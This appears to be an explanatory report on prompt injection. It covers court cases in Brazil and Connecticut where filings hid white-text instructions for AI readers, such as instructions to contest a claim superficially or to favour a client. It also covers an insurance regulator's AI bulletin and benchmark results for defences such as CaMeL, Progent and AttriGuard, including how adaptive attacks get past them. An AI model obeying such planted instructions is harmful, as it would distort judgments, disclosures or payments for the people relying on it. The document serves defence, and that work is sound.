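The bulletin mainly reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions they make with AI. Those decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. It says each insurer should have a written AI programme, with senior managers responsible for it, and lists claims payment and fraud detection among the areas to cover. Controls should be strictest where a mistake could hurt consumers most, and the insurer should also consider how far people are involved in the final decision. The programme must also cover AI from outside suppliers.

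The NAIC wants insurers to address, among other things, the "currency, lineage, quality, integrity" of data, which bears directly on the documents an agent reads. Currency means whether the information is up to date, which is the problem with last year's policy. Lineage is close to provenance, so an insurer might reasonably have to show whether a loss history came from the previous insurer or through the broker. The bulletin was probably written with statistical models in mind, but in an investigation regulators can ask for this documentation about any AI system.

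The bulletin is less helpful when a claimant's planted instruction succeeds. It aims to prevent unlawful decisions that harm consumers, and overpaying a motorist's claim doesn't harm the motorist. The insurer bears the loss at first, although other customers may eventually pay for it through higher premiums.

It applies more clearly when an insurer overreacts to the threat. Suppose the insurer's software rejects any medical report that contains hidden text. If that text is only an image description in the clinic's template, an honest patient loses her claim. An insurer that never checked why the software rejected the report would have trouble defending the decision as accurate.

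## What has happened in courts and law firms?

There have been confirmed cases of planted instructions in courts, but not at mortgage lenders or insurers. Since May 2026, Brazilian judges have fined several lawyers for hiding instructions to AI systems in court documents. In August, a judge in Connecticut penalised a man representing himself for doing the same. No published account describes hidden text changing a ruling.

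### Why lawyers have to read what their opponents write

Suppose a tenant sues her letting firm because the boiler in her home leaked carbon monoxide. The firm's solicitor receives her written claim, statements from two neighbours, a report from an engineer she hired, and years of her emails. Most of the people who wrote these want the firm to lose. The firm can ignore an invoice from a stranger, but its solicitor has to read these documents closely and respond by a deadline.

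AI tools now do some of that reading. In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, Smith (2026), a London litigation lawyer, describes solicitors using them to sort and summarise the other side's documents, and to build chronologies from witness statements and expert reports. Smith thinks the opposing solicitor, rather than the judge, is the reader most likely to put a document through AI. That may well be true in England, but several Brazilian courts have their own AI systems.

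### The Parauapebas case

Two lawyers filed a claim in a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, for a farm machinery operator who was suing his employer for overtime and other pay. The filing contained an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI reading it to contest the claim superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other commands it received.

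According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the court's AI tool, Galileu, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that a regional labour court in another part of Brazil had developed Galileu, and a national council then gave it to other courts. The court in this case made the text visible by changing its colour.

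The judge fined the two lawyers jointly in May 2026. The claim was worth R$842,500, and he set the fine at 10%:

0.10 × R$842,500 = R$84,250

The judge could have set the fine as high as 20%. He held that hiding a command for the court's AI is not part of representing a client. The fine applied only to the worker's lawyers, and the worker still won part of his claim. The Pará bar also suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution, Jornal do Tocantins reports.

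The wording is odd if the lawyers had only the court in mind, because the defendant, not the court, contests a claim. The instruction would have suited an AI tool that the employer's lawyer was using to draft a defence. The judge thought it could have either produced a weak defence or distorted a draft judgment.

The employer never responded to the claim or came to the hearing, so there was no defence to weaken. OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, confirms that the judge decided the case in the employer's absence. But if the employer had hired a lawyer who pasted the claim into an ordinary chatbot, Galileu would not have alerted the lawyer. The lawyer might then have filed a weak defence without ever knowing the reason.

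### Brazil's higher courts

On 20 May, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the country's highest court for most non-constitutional cases, opened police and internal inquiries into hidden commands in its files. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) quotes the court's president at the time, Herman Benjamin, as saying that its AI system, STJ Logos, has specific commands that stop such tricks from working. The court said its security had neutralised the attempts and that it would now record them in the case files. The reports don't describe any independent test of the system.

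A group of lawyers had taken 11 suspected cases to four of the court's judges that week, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The cases were criminal and came from three states and the Federal District.

Other courts also found hidden text. *Prompt injection no TJMG* (Ferraz, 2026) describes two cases in the state of Minas Gerais in May. *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026) reports that in June the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for using prompt injection, before the court's formal notice had arrived. By July, the council that oversees Brazil's courts no longer considered the risk merely hypothetical, according to its technical note (CNJ, 2026).

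Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court, had its first such case in September. Its technology office found small white text in an appeal assigned to Justice Cristiano Zanin. Zanin fined the lawyer two monthly minimum wages and notified prosecutors and the bar. His office told the magazine Veja that it doesn't use AI to analyse cases (*Supremo descobre primeira tentativa de fraude com IA*). By 25 September, Justice Alexandre de Moraes had voted to support the fine. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and said "anguish" had driven him to it.

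Five days later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026) says the lawyer was defending a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings. The court's security system had found that the document's header instructed AI to refuse all commands from GPT.

Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* covers several more cases. It also promotes a company's detector, so it may overstate how widespread the problem is. Its accounts of the Supreme Court and Parauapebas cases agree with the other reports.

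| Court | What the hidden text asked AI to do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | Always favour the client in summaries | Fine, and referral to the bar and police |
| Belo Horizonte, Minas Gerais | Grant the requests without careful analysis | Fine, and referral to the bar and police |
| A São Paulo labour court | Draft a judgment rejecting the worker's claim | Two lawyers fined ten minimum wages |
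| STJ, Sixth Panel | Read a criminal appeal in the defence's favour | Referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| STJ, Second Panel | Not reported | A municipality fined 10% of the claim's value |
| Supreme Court, Zanin | Grant the appeal | Fine of two minimum wages, and referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| Supreme Court, Moraes | Refuse all commands from GPT | Fine of R$5,000, and referral to the bar and prosecutors |

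The best count comes from the STJ. On 11 November its new president, Luis Felipe Salomão, said the court had searched nearly 6 million filings. Software flagged 116, and people had so far confirmed hidden commands in 40 of them, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That is about one filing in

6,000,000 ÷ 40 = 150,000

Commands were roughly a hundred times as common in the CVs that Zhang and colleagues studied as in the court filings. A lawyer has more to lose than a job applicant, and some of the 6 million filings may date from before anyone expected a court to use AI. The search may also have missed many commands. Only about a third of the software's alarms had led to a confirmed case, which is a good reason to have a person check each alarm before anyone accuses a lawyer of fraud.

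The television programme *Fantástico* counted 83 cases across state courts and the two high courts. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) repeats the figure. It is a journalists' tally and probably overlaps with the STJ's 40, so adding the two could count some cases twice.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over access to his health records and also claimed discrimination and breach of privacy. In a filing that Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates to 26 July 2026, he used tiny white type to instruct any AI reviewing the document to agree with it and to treat a court clerk's earlier refusal as an error that needed correcting.

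Two of his filings seemed to have more white space than the others, which led to the discovery of the hidden text. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, says someone working for the court noticed the extra space. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say the judge, Walter Spader, noticed it while reading on paper. In both accounts, a person found the text without detection software.

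Koebler's news site, 404 Media, then downloaded the filings from the court's website and confirmed that they contained the hidden text. Anyone who gave one of these public copies to an AI tool would therefore have given it the hidden instructions too. The instructions were crude enough that many current models would probably have ignored them.

After the court warned Elliott about concealing text, he did it again. On the morning of his hearing, he filed a document containing a hidden greeting and a link to a video. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that these later messages were nonsense, not instructions to an AI.

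### Why the judge punished an attempt that couldn't work

Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, where white text doesn't show. Elliott's instructions therefore couldn't have influenced him, but Spader still imposed a penalty on 6 August.

He reasoned that the attempt itself was wrong. In a passage quoted by Mondaq, he wrote that a hidden falsehood is still improper "even when the person it was meant to deceive happens never to read it". He also pointed out that Elliott had aimed the text at any tool a reader might use. Those readers included the company's lawyers, whom the court's AI policy didn't protect.

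Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a message to the judge that the other side doesn't see. Courts forbid these because each side must be able to answer whatever might influence the decision. He gave the example of a party who arranges for an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror. The comparison works well for text aimed at a court but less well when the target is the opponent's AI, because no one is secretly communicating with the judge and the conduct is closer to sabotaging the other side's work.

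Connecticut had recently adopted a court rule on AI, after lawyers filed documents that cited invented cases. The rule didn't help much here because it requires people to check an AI tool's output, and Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader relied instead on a court's inherent authority to protect its own proceedings, as Berman (2026) explains in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*. Spader also cited a Brazilian labour ruling from May, evidently the Parauapebas one, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. He was open about using AI this way and said he welcomed honest use of it.

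The penalty was mild. Elliott can continue his case, but he lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper copies to the court. Paper is a sensible remedy because white text disappears when printed. Alston & Bird thinks this is the first US decision of its kind, as do Bush and Gray. It is an unpublished ruling by a trial judge, so other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

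### Was it an audit?

Elliott told the court that he was auditing its AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read them. He said the later hidden messages were a joke. Spader didn't believe him.

He gave 404 Media a more careful argument. If the court had no AI review system, he said, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it had one, the audit would confirm it. He concluded that it was hard to see any abuse.

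This leaves out the most important risk, that an AI system could have obeyed the instruction and a clerk or opposing lawyer could have relied on the result without noticing. Elliott asked the AI to take his side, but he could have run his test harmlessly by asking for an out-of-place word, like the "Madagascar" in Jason Gibson's exam question. That would have exposed an AI reader without telling it what to conclude.

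Litigants can still reasonably want to know whether a person has read their motions. When a court publishes how it uses AI, as the Connecticut judge did in this ruling, they have less reason to try to find out for themselves.

### Disclosure

In most civil cases, each side has to search its own files and hand over relevant documents, including ones unhelpful to its own case. English lawyers call this disclosure and Americans call it discovery. The letting firm might have to search 60,000 emails. An AI tool can rate each email for relevance, so that lawyers read only the ones it rates highly.

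A planted instruction could hide an email from either side. Suppose a manager ignored an emailed warning about the boiler and later added a line to the email telling any AI to treat it as irrelevant. If the firm's solicitor uses a tool that follows the instruction, the firm will fail to hand over a document it was required to give the tenant, and the solicitor won't know. If the firm does hand over the email, the tenant's solicitor may use a tool that ranks it last.

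Smith asks whether an instruction that blunt could defeat a review, but doesn't claim that anyone has tried it. He also thinks the risk is easy to overstate. People wrote most of the documents in a typical review before anyone expected a dispute, so they had no reason to include instructions for a lawyer's software. The main risk is in material that people created once they expected a lawsuit.

That seems right, and it helps the solicitor decide where to look. If 57,000 of the 60,000 emails are older than the tenant's first complaint, the other 3,000 deserve most of the attention. But this only works if the dates are reliable, because the manager could edit an old file after the complaint.

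Old documents can also contain instructions that somebody planted for a different purpose. In a dispute about unfair hiring, the employer's files will include CVs, and a few may contain hidden text meant for a recruiter's software. A lawyer's review tool will also read that text, and nobody has tested how the tool would respond.

### Checking the documents behind a summary

Smith advises lawyers never to rely on an AI summary of someone else's material without checking the underlying documents. Spader described a broader duty for lawyers and people representing themselves to "know and to review what they feed into these systems" as well as what comes out.

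Alston & Bird suggests checking a PDF for hidden text by copying its contents into a plain text editor, where white or tiny letters look like any others. This takes a minute for a ten-page claim but is impractical for 60,000 emails.

Checking sources works well when a summary contains something false. If the tool reports that the engineer found no fault with the boiler, the solicitor can open the engineer's report to check. But checking sources can't reveal a document that the tool left out.

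Lawyers can read a random sample of what the tool rejected, but a sample is good at finding common mistakes and bad at finding a single buried email. If the tool rejected 57,000 emails and the solicitor reads 300 of them, the chance that the manager's email is among them is

300 ÷ 57,000 ≈ 0.5%

The solicitor would do better to read everything the manager wrote about the boiler, whatever rating the tool gave it.

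### Keeping clients' secrets

A law firm's AI tool may be able to search confidential advice to a client while it reads documents from that client's opponent. If it can also send information out, it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Smith mentions EchoLeak as a warning. The known court cases were attempts to influence a judgement, but an opponent could also have reason to steal information. For example, the letting firm's solicitor has notes on what the firm would pay to settle, which the tenant would want to see.

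Providers of legal AI tools told Smith that their platforms treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference material, separate from the user's instructions. They also accept that no system can certify a document as free of planted instructions. Labeling a document as untrusted does not guarantee that the AI will ignore instructions inside it, so a law firm should ask its provider how the separation works.

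Checking a document for hidden text can itself expose confidential information. Estado de Minas promotes a free detector that lets lawyers upload a PDF or Word file. That may be fine for a claim that is already public, but uploading a client's private contract gives a confidential document to another company, so the lawyer first needs to know what that company does with the file. Pasting the text into an editor on the lawyer's own computer avoids the problem.

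Menna Barreto (2025) observes in *Uso ético da IA na prática jurídica* that clients may not know their lawyer uses AI. Brazil's national bar recommends that lawyers formalise their intention to use it before they start.

### Hidden text from somebody else

The lawyer whom Moraes fined said he hadn't written the hidden instruction and had only filed a document that another lawyer had prepared. Moraes rejected this explanation, and the lawyer has appealed.

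His explanation could be true. An order to refuse all commands from GPT doesn't obviously help a criminal defendant, since it would mostly stop a tool from working. It may have been left in by someone who didn't want others to run the document through a chatbot. But he signed the document, and the court held him responsible for it. Estado de Minas warns that templates from the internet and other people's drafts can carry hidden commands into a lawyer's filing, and that Brazil's higher courts haven't accepted ignorance as an excuse.

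This is strict but fairly easy to comply with, because a lawyer can select all the text in a draft and turn it black before filing. A court could still reasonably be more lenient with someone who missed an old line in a template than with someone who kept hiding text after a warning.

Courts may also fine the client. When the STJ's Second Panel found white text in a municipality's appeal, it fined the municipality, even though the municipality's attorney had signed the document. The Parauapebas judge, by contrast, fined only the lawyers.

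Evidence needs different treatment. Suppose the letting firm gives its solicitor the plumber's report on the boiler, and the report contains a hidden line. Smith notes that a solicitor could easily pass such a document on without knowing. A solicitor who does find the line shouldn't just delete it, because that would alter evidence. It would be safer to keep the original intact and tell the other side about the hidden line.

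### The cases that nobody has found

Nearly all the text in these cases was easy to recognise once someone looked. The Parauapebas instruction was in capital letters, addressed artificial intelligence by name, and misspelled its first word. Elliott's left gaps on the page. Smith points out that people caught these attempts because they were crude, and that a competent one might show none of these signs.

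Suppose, as a made-up example, that lawyers file 100 crude instructions and 100 subtle ones, and courts find 90 of the crude ones but only 5 of the subtle ones. About 95% of the known cases will then be crude, even though half of all the attempts were subtle. The real detection rates are unknown, and there may be hardly any subtle attempts. A list of fined lawyers can't show whether that is so, and neither can the STJ's search, which started from what its software could flag.

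Subtle instructions are especially hard to define in legal documents, because lawyers openly tell the reader what to conclude. For example, a pleading might say that the court should give no weight to an engineer's second report. This is ordinary advocacy that the other side can see and answer, but it might also lead an AI tool to leave the report out of a summary. Legal documents, like addresses on a web form, also contain genuine orders, such as to summon a witness or notify a party.

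Nearly all the known cases also involve court filings, which judges read and courts can search. Documents that parties disclose to each other mostly stay private, and a law firm that finds a planted instruction in one may prefer to use it in settlement talks than to make it public. A firm whose AI tool followed such an instruction may not know that it happened.

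## Which safeguards work, and what does each leave open?

One of the simplest safeguards between an outsider's message and an agent's action is to turn all the text in a document black, which takes a lawyer a minute and can reveal text hidden in white. Other safeguards may include a detector, the model's training, limits on what the agent can do, and a person who approves the result.

### Cleaning the file

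Ordinary software can keep text that people can't see from reaching an agent. It draws each page as a picture, reads the words off the picture and passes only those words to the agent. This removes white text, comments and metadata without anyone having to judge whether they are hostile.

The software can also keep both the page image and the text layer and compare them. If the image shows £180 and the text layer has £1,800, the software can hold the invoice for a person to check. This helps with honest files too, because a bookkeeper's PAID stamp appears in the image even when it is missing from the text layer.

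Reading text from an image introduces mistakes, and misreading a 1 as a 7 in an account number can be expensive. A lawyer may also need some hidden content, such as the tracked changes in a contract. Since hidden text is often harmless, it is usually better to remove it, keep the original file and continue than to reject the file. The software also needs a minimum text size and contrast, since some models can read text too faint for a person to see.

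Cleaning does not remove a planted instruction or a false account number written in ordinary visible text. Cleaning has also had little testing. AgentDojo, which most of the studies below use, puts planted text directly into the results of the agent's tools, so those studies don't measure how well a firm's software handles a doctored PDF.

### Marking text by source

Developers can put markers around outside text and tell the model that everything between them is data. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) tested a version of this called Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the markers and 16.9% without them. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) found similar rates for GPT-4o, 27.3% with markers and 26.2% without. Repeating the user's request around the outside text worked better, cutting GPT-4o's rate to 18.6%, but that is still far too high for an agent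 that can make payments.

Both teams were promoting their own defences, which gave them a reason to choose weak ones for comparison. Still, both found almost no benefit from markers on these models, which fits the earlier evidence that a passage's style influences models more than its label does.

Labels that record where text came from are much more useful to ordinary software outside the model than to the model itself. If the label shows that an account number came from an email, a program can block the payment, however persuasive the email was. But labeling text correctly is hard. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that these systems generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so an outsider's email gets the wrong label when an employee pastes it in. They add that in one Microsoft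 design, text with no label counts as trusted. A firm should want unlabeled text to be treated as untrusted by default.

### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a large property company receives 20,000 documents a month, and 2 of them contain planted instructions. It buys a detector that catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In an average month it gets

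2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms

19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alarms

So the share of alarms that are true is

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 200) ≈ 0.9%

An employee would check about 112 flagged documents for each hostile one. Seeing mostly false alarms would prepare the employee poorly to recognize a real one. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless documents.

The detector is more useful if the company applies it where a mistake would be costly. Suppose 300 of the 20,000 documents ask for a change to somebody's payment details, and both hostile documents are among them. The detector then raises about 3 false alarms a month for the same 1.8 true ones, and somebody can check every alarm properly. Instead of blocking a flagged document, the software could let the agent read it without access to its tools.

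Real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used classifier that scans everything the agent's tools return. It wrongly intervened in 61% to 65% of harmless tasks, and attacks still succeeded 10% to 18% of the time on average. (A task can involve several documents, so the false alarm rate per document would be lower.)

He and colleagues had better results with PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose language model to find and remove planted instructions. Against fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 16.9% to 0.5%. But when an attacker could keep revising the text, 29.5% of the attacks succeeded. A detector is therefore worth having against crude, mass-produced attacks, but having one doesn't justify giving an agent more power.

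### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train a model to follow the user and ignore instructions in the data. He et al. tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on a small Llama model. Neither type of attack they tried succeeded against either method. But even without an attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 35.3% to 17.6% with StruQ and to 23.5% with SecAlign.

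A newer version, Meta SecAlign, seems to avoid that cost. On a larger Llama model, it cut the success rate of one attack from 22.1% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack rose from 59.8% to 78.3%. He and colleagues think the rise is mostly because the extra training fixed small formatting errors that the original model often made in its tool calls, such as a missing bracket. A model that already formats its calls correctly wouldn't gain much. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time when the attacker could adapt.

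Training a model to ignore every request in an email would also stop an intake agent from doing its job. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar.

The benchmark figures barely measure this drawback. He and colleagues removed tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", because an attacker could add an item to the list. This was reasonable for their study and removed only 4 of 96 tasks, but a large share of the messages in the letting firm's inbox contain requests.

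### Separating the reader from the tools

A firm can use a model that has no tools to read incoming documents, instead of training one model to resist malicious instructions in everything it reads. From a plumber's invoice, the reading model fills in a few fixed fields, such as supplier, property, invoice number and amount. A separate component then acts on the fields and does not receive the invoice.

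As with the web forms, the fields must be too restricted to hold a sentence. If a designer adds a free-text "notes" field and passes it to a model with tools, a planted instruction can reach that model again.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known full version of this idea. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a two-model design that Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If a manager at the letting firm asked it to pay the plumber's latest invoice, it would work like this:

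1. A planning model reads the manager's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to find the invoice, get the amount from it, look up the plumber's account in the firm's records, and pay.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the invoice to a reading model with no tools, which returns a number.
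4. The interpreter tags that number with where it came from and who may see it. Anything the program calculates from the number gets the same tags.
5. Before each tool runs, a short rule checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

A sentence in the invoice can't add a payment or an email to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the sentence. It can only change the value that the reader returns.

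### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

He et al. also found that no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but they measured a much larger loss of performance. Without an attack, CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.0% of tasks, compared with 57.6% for the undefended agent. Under attack, the two were almost equal, at 42.5% and 42.7%, because planted instructions often distracted the undefended agent from its task. CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task, compared with 11 seconds with no defence.

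The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. CaMeL's 77% came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The planner has to write a correct program before it reads any of the documents, and a weaker model will make more mistakes. He and colleagues were also testing a system that competes with their own. A firm considering this design would have to measure how much performance it loses on its own work. The security result looks solid, because two teams obtained it and it follows from how the system is built.

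*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that no plan made in advance can handle a task whose steps are written in the outside document. If a managing agent sends the letting firm a checklist for closing a tenancy, the planner can't write the program without reading the checklist. The firm could write its own standard checklist for routine cases, or have a person read the unusual ones.

### What still gets through

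Suppose an email in the plumber's name gives new bank details, and the letting firm's reader returns a supplier from the firm's list, a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number. Every field is valid, but the account belongs to a fraudster, which nobody could tell from the digits. The reader extracted the details correctly, and the email didn't need to contain an instruction to the AI.

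CaMeL's tags can catch this only if someone has written the right rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address still has its "untrusted" tag when it reaches the tool that sends the message, but the rule checks only the subject and body, so the message goes out anyway.

CaMeLoT, the successor system described by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids the agent to send money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. This would block the payment to the fraudulent account, but it would also block payment of every ordinary invoice, because amounts such as the plumber's £180 come from the invoice PDF, which is untrusted. The letting firm would do better to apply the strict rule only to the recipient and put a limit on the amount.

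CaMeLoT can also require that one step come before another, such as an approval before a payment. If a plan lacks the approval, the system sends the planner a description of the problem and requests a new plan, so the firm doesn't discover the omission halfway through the job. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it checks some paths that the program would never take.

Tags can also miss an outsider's influence on a choice. Suppose the program pays from the main account if an invoice is urgent and otherwise adds it to Friday's batch. The firm wrote both options, so neither has an "untrusted" tag, yet the plumber's wording decides between them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, shows that tags that follow values but not choices aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode also tags the results of such choices. Narisetty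 and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers also showed that private information can leak indirectly, for example through an error the attacker triggers.

The separation can fail when several agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), two agents receive planted text as the output of a tool and safely treat it as data. But a third agent, which handles email, has a planner that reads the text directly and sends private information to the attacker.

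A misleading summary also gets past most of these defences. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded attacks that produce only text, and so did He and colleagues. This is a serious gap for an insurer whose claims handler relies on a summary, or for an employer whose agent scores CVs. Both need a separate check, such as having an employee read the original.

### Narrow permissions and approved destinations

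The letting firm can limit the damage from all these gaps by giving the agent fewer tools. An agent that records invoices doesn't need to edit suppliers' bank details or send mail outside the firm. Without the tools for those actions, it can't take them even if a planted instruction persuades it to try.

Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values. A firm can add it to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company developing agent security tools, tested Progent on parts of AgentDojo with a small Qwen model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weak point, a language model that can loosen the rules during a task. Attacks of this type succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

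That is encouraging but weak evidence. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and the attack was a single handwritten template that the attacker didn't improve after failures. It succeeded less often than the standard attack, probably because the polite wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. With the defence, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

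Much of this drawback comes from having a model write rules for tasks it hasn't seen before. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with a defence that limits the agent to a list of approved tools, which wrongly intervened in 96% of harmless tasks when used with Qwen3-Max. Writing rules is easier for a firm whose agent does the same job every day, because an employee can write them once and correct them when they block legitimate work.

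The firm also needs a list of approved destinations for every channel the agent can use to send data. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses didn't stop PipeLeak, because that attack sent data out by email. For a customer service agent that has to write to strangers, a workable rule is to send a customer's information only to the address already in that customer's record. The firm is still exposed if a criminal controls a real customer's mailbox or if the agent can change the address in the record.

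### Repeating a step to see what caused it

Some newer defences try to work out what prompted an agent's proposed action. AttriGuard, developed by He and colleagues, lets the agent read everything as usual. After the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard has it repeat the step with the outside text rewritten to sound less like an order. For instance, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. AttriGuard blocks the original call unless the agent proposes it again or proposes one that a judging model considers equivalent for the user's task.

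The main test used AgentDojo, four models and four fixed styles of attack, and no attack succeeded. The defended agent took about three times as long as an undefended one and lost about 3% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against attackers who adapted. For 61 randomly chosen cases, they gave an attacking model a description of the defence, feedback on each failure and up to 200 attempts per case. It succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a particular website, which can look like normal information gathering. This is one of the more demanding tests in this literature, but AttriGuard ran at a stricter setting than in the main test, so the figure for lost usefulness doesn't apply here.

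AgentSentry (Zhang and colleagues) also repeats steps, but it is designed to let the job continue. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry reruns the agent's next step without carrying out the action, using both the original text and a version with the suspected instructions removed. If the proposed action depends on those instructions, the agent continues from the cleaned version.

AgentSentry stopped all 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of three models, two of which, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, are now old. It wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model, and roughly doubled task time. In longer workflows, where planted text might take effect many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

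Zhang and colleagues then designed 36 attacks against AgentSentry's own methods. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and 2 of those 19 got past AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry checks for text that gives orders, but it cannot verify whether a plausible value is true. A fraudulent account number could get through the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard, and it did worse than in tests by its developers, He and colleagues. On average, attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 7.3% of the time, depending on the model, and AttriGuard wrongly intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two teams used different models, and He and colleagues had left out tasks that give control to the document. Still, a buyer should probably give more weight to tests that a defence's developers didn't run, although rivals also have an interest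 in the results.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, try to reduce the cost by using fixed checks first. SIEVE draws up the expected steps from the user's request, including where each value should come from, and allows any tool call that clearly matches. Only the remaining calls go to a model, which can contribute to the decision to approve the call, block it or ask the user. Attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time on AgentDojo and 5.94% on AgentLure, a test closer to an intake workflow, in which the agent has to work out what to do from the documents. Liang and colleagues also tested SIEVE against attackers who knew how it worked, but gave each only one attempt.

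They also describe a case that is hard for any such system. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document gives both the real account and a false "service fee" payable to someone else. Checking tools and sources can't separate the two payments, because both use the same tool and both account numbers come from the same document, so someone has to know whether the fee is real.

### When a person has to approve

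When software can't decide, it can ask a person. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent requests produce approval fatigue, where people start approving requests without really looking. That seems likely, but they give no measurements.

The defence tests also don't measure how careless real approvers become. In SIEVE's evaluation, the user was played by a program, which answered each question from information about the task and didn't get bored as a person might. Progent's developers simulated a user who approves automatically. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks in those tests still succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, which suggests that fixed rules can limit the harm a careless approver does.

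The number of requests is something a firm can control. If the property company asked for approval after each of its 20,000 documents, its staff would face about

20,000 ÷ 22 ≈ 909 requests per working day

and only one in 10,000 would involve a hostile document. If it asked only about the 300 changes to payment details, they would face about 14 a day, and one in 150 would be hostile. Few people would read 909 requests carefully, but somebody could reasonably read 14.

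The approver also needs enough information to judge the change. A box that only asks "Update supplier details?" makes it easy to approve without checking. A better one shows the old and new account numbers side by side, the email the new one came from, and whether the firm has ever paid that account. Ordinary software should fill in this information from the records, because a planted instruction may have influenced any explanation the agent writes.

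Even a careful approver can't tell from an email whether a supplier has changed banks. To check, someone has to call the supplier on a number the firm already had. A number in the email or the attached invoice is no use, since the fraudster may answer it.

### One request to change bank details

Suppose a criminal has broken into the plumber's mailbox. The criminal emails the letting firm from the plumber's real address, asking it to pay his £1,240 boiler invoice into a new account. The criminal also adds a line of white text telling any AI system that the firm has already confirmed the change.

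| Safeguard | Hidden line | False account number |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Lets it through, because the email comes from the plumber's real account | Lets it through for the same reason |
| Reading the words off a picture of the email | Removes it | Leaves it, because it is in plain sight |
| Source marking | Labels it, but the model may still obey | Labels it, which helps only if a later rule checks the label |
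| Detector | May catch it | Probably misses it, because real suppliers write the same thing |
| Model trained to ignore instructions in data | Will probably ignore it | Still reports the number, as it should |
| Reader with fixed fields | Keeps the sentence away from the tools | Passes it on as a valid number |
| Origin tags | Stop it from adding a step to the plan | Stop the payment if a rule refuses accounts that come from email |
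| Narrow permissions | Prevent the agent from marking the change as confirmed | Prevent the agent from changing the account itself |
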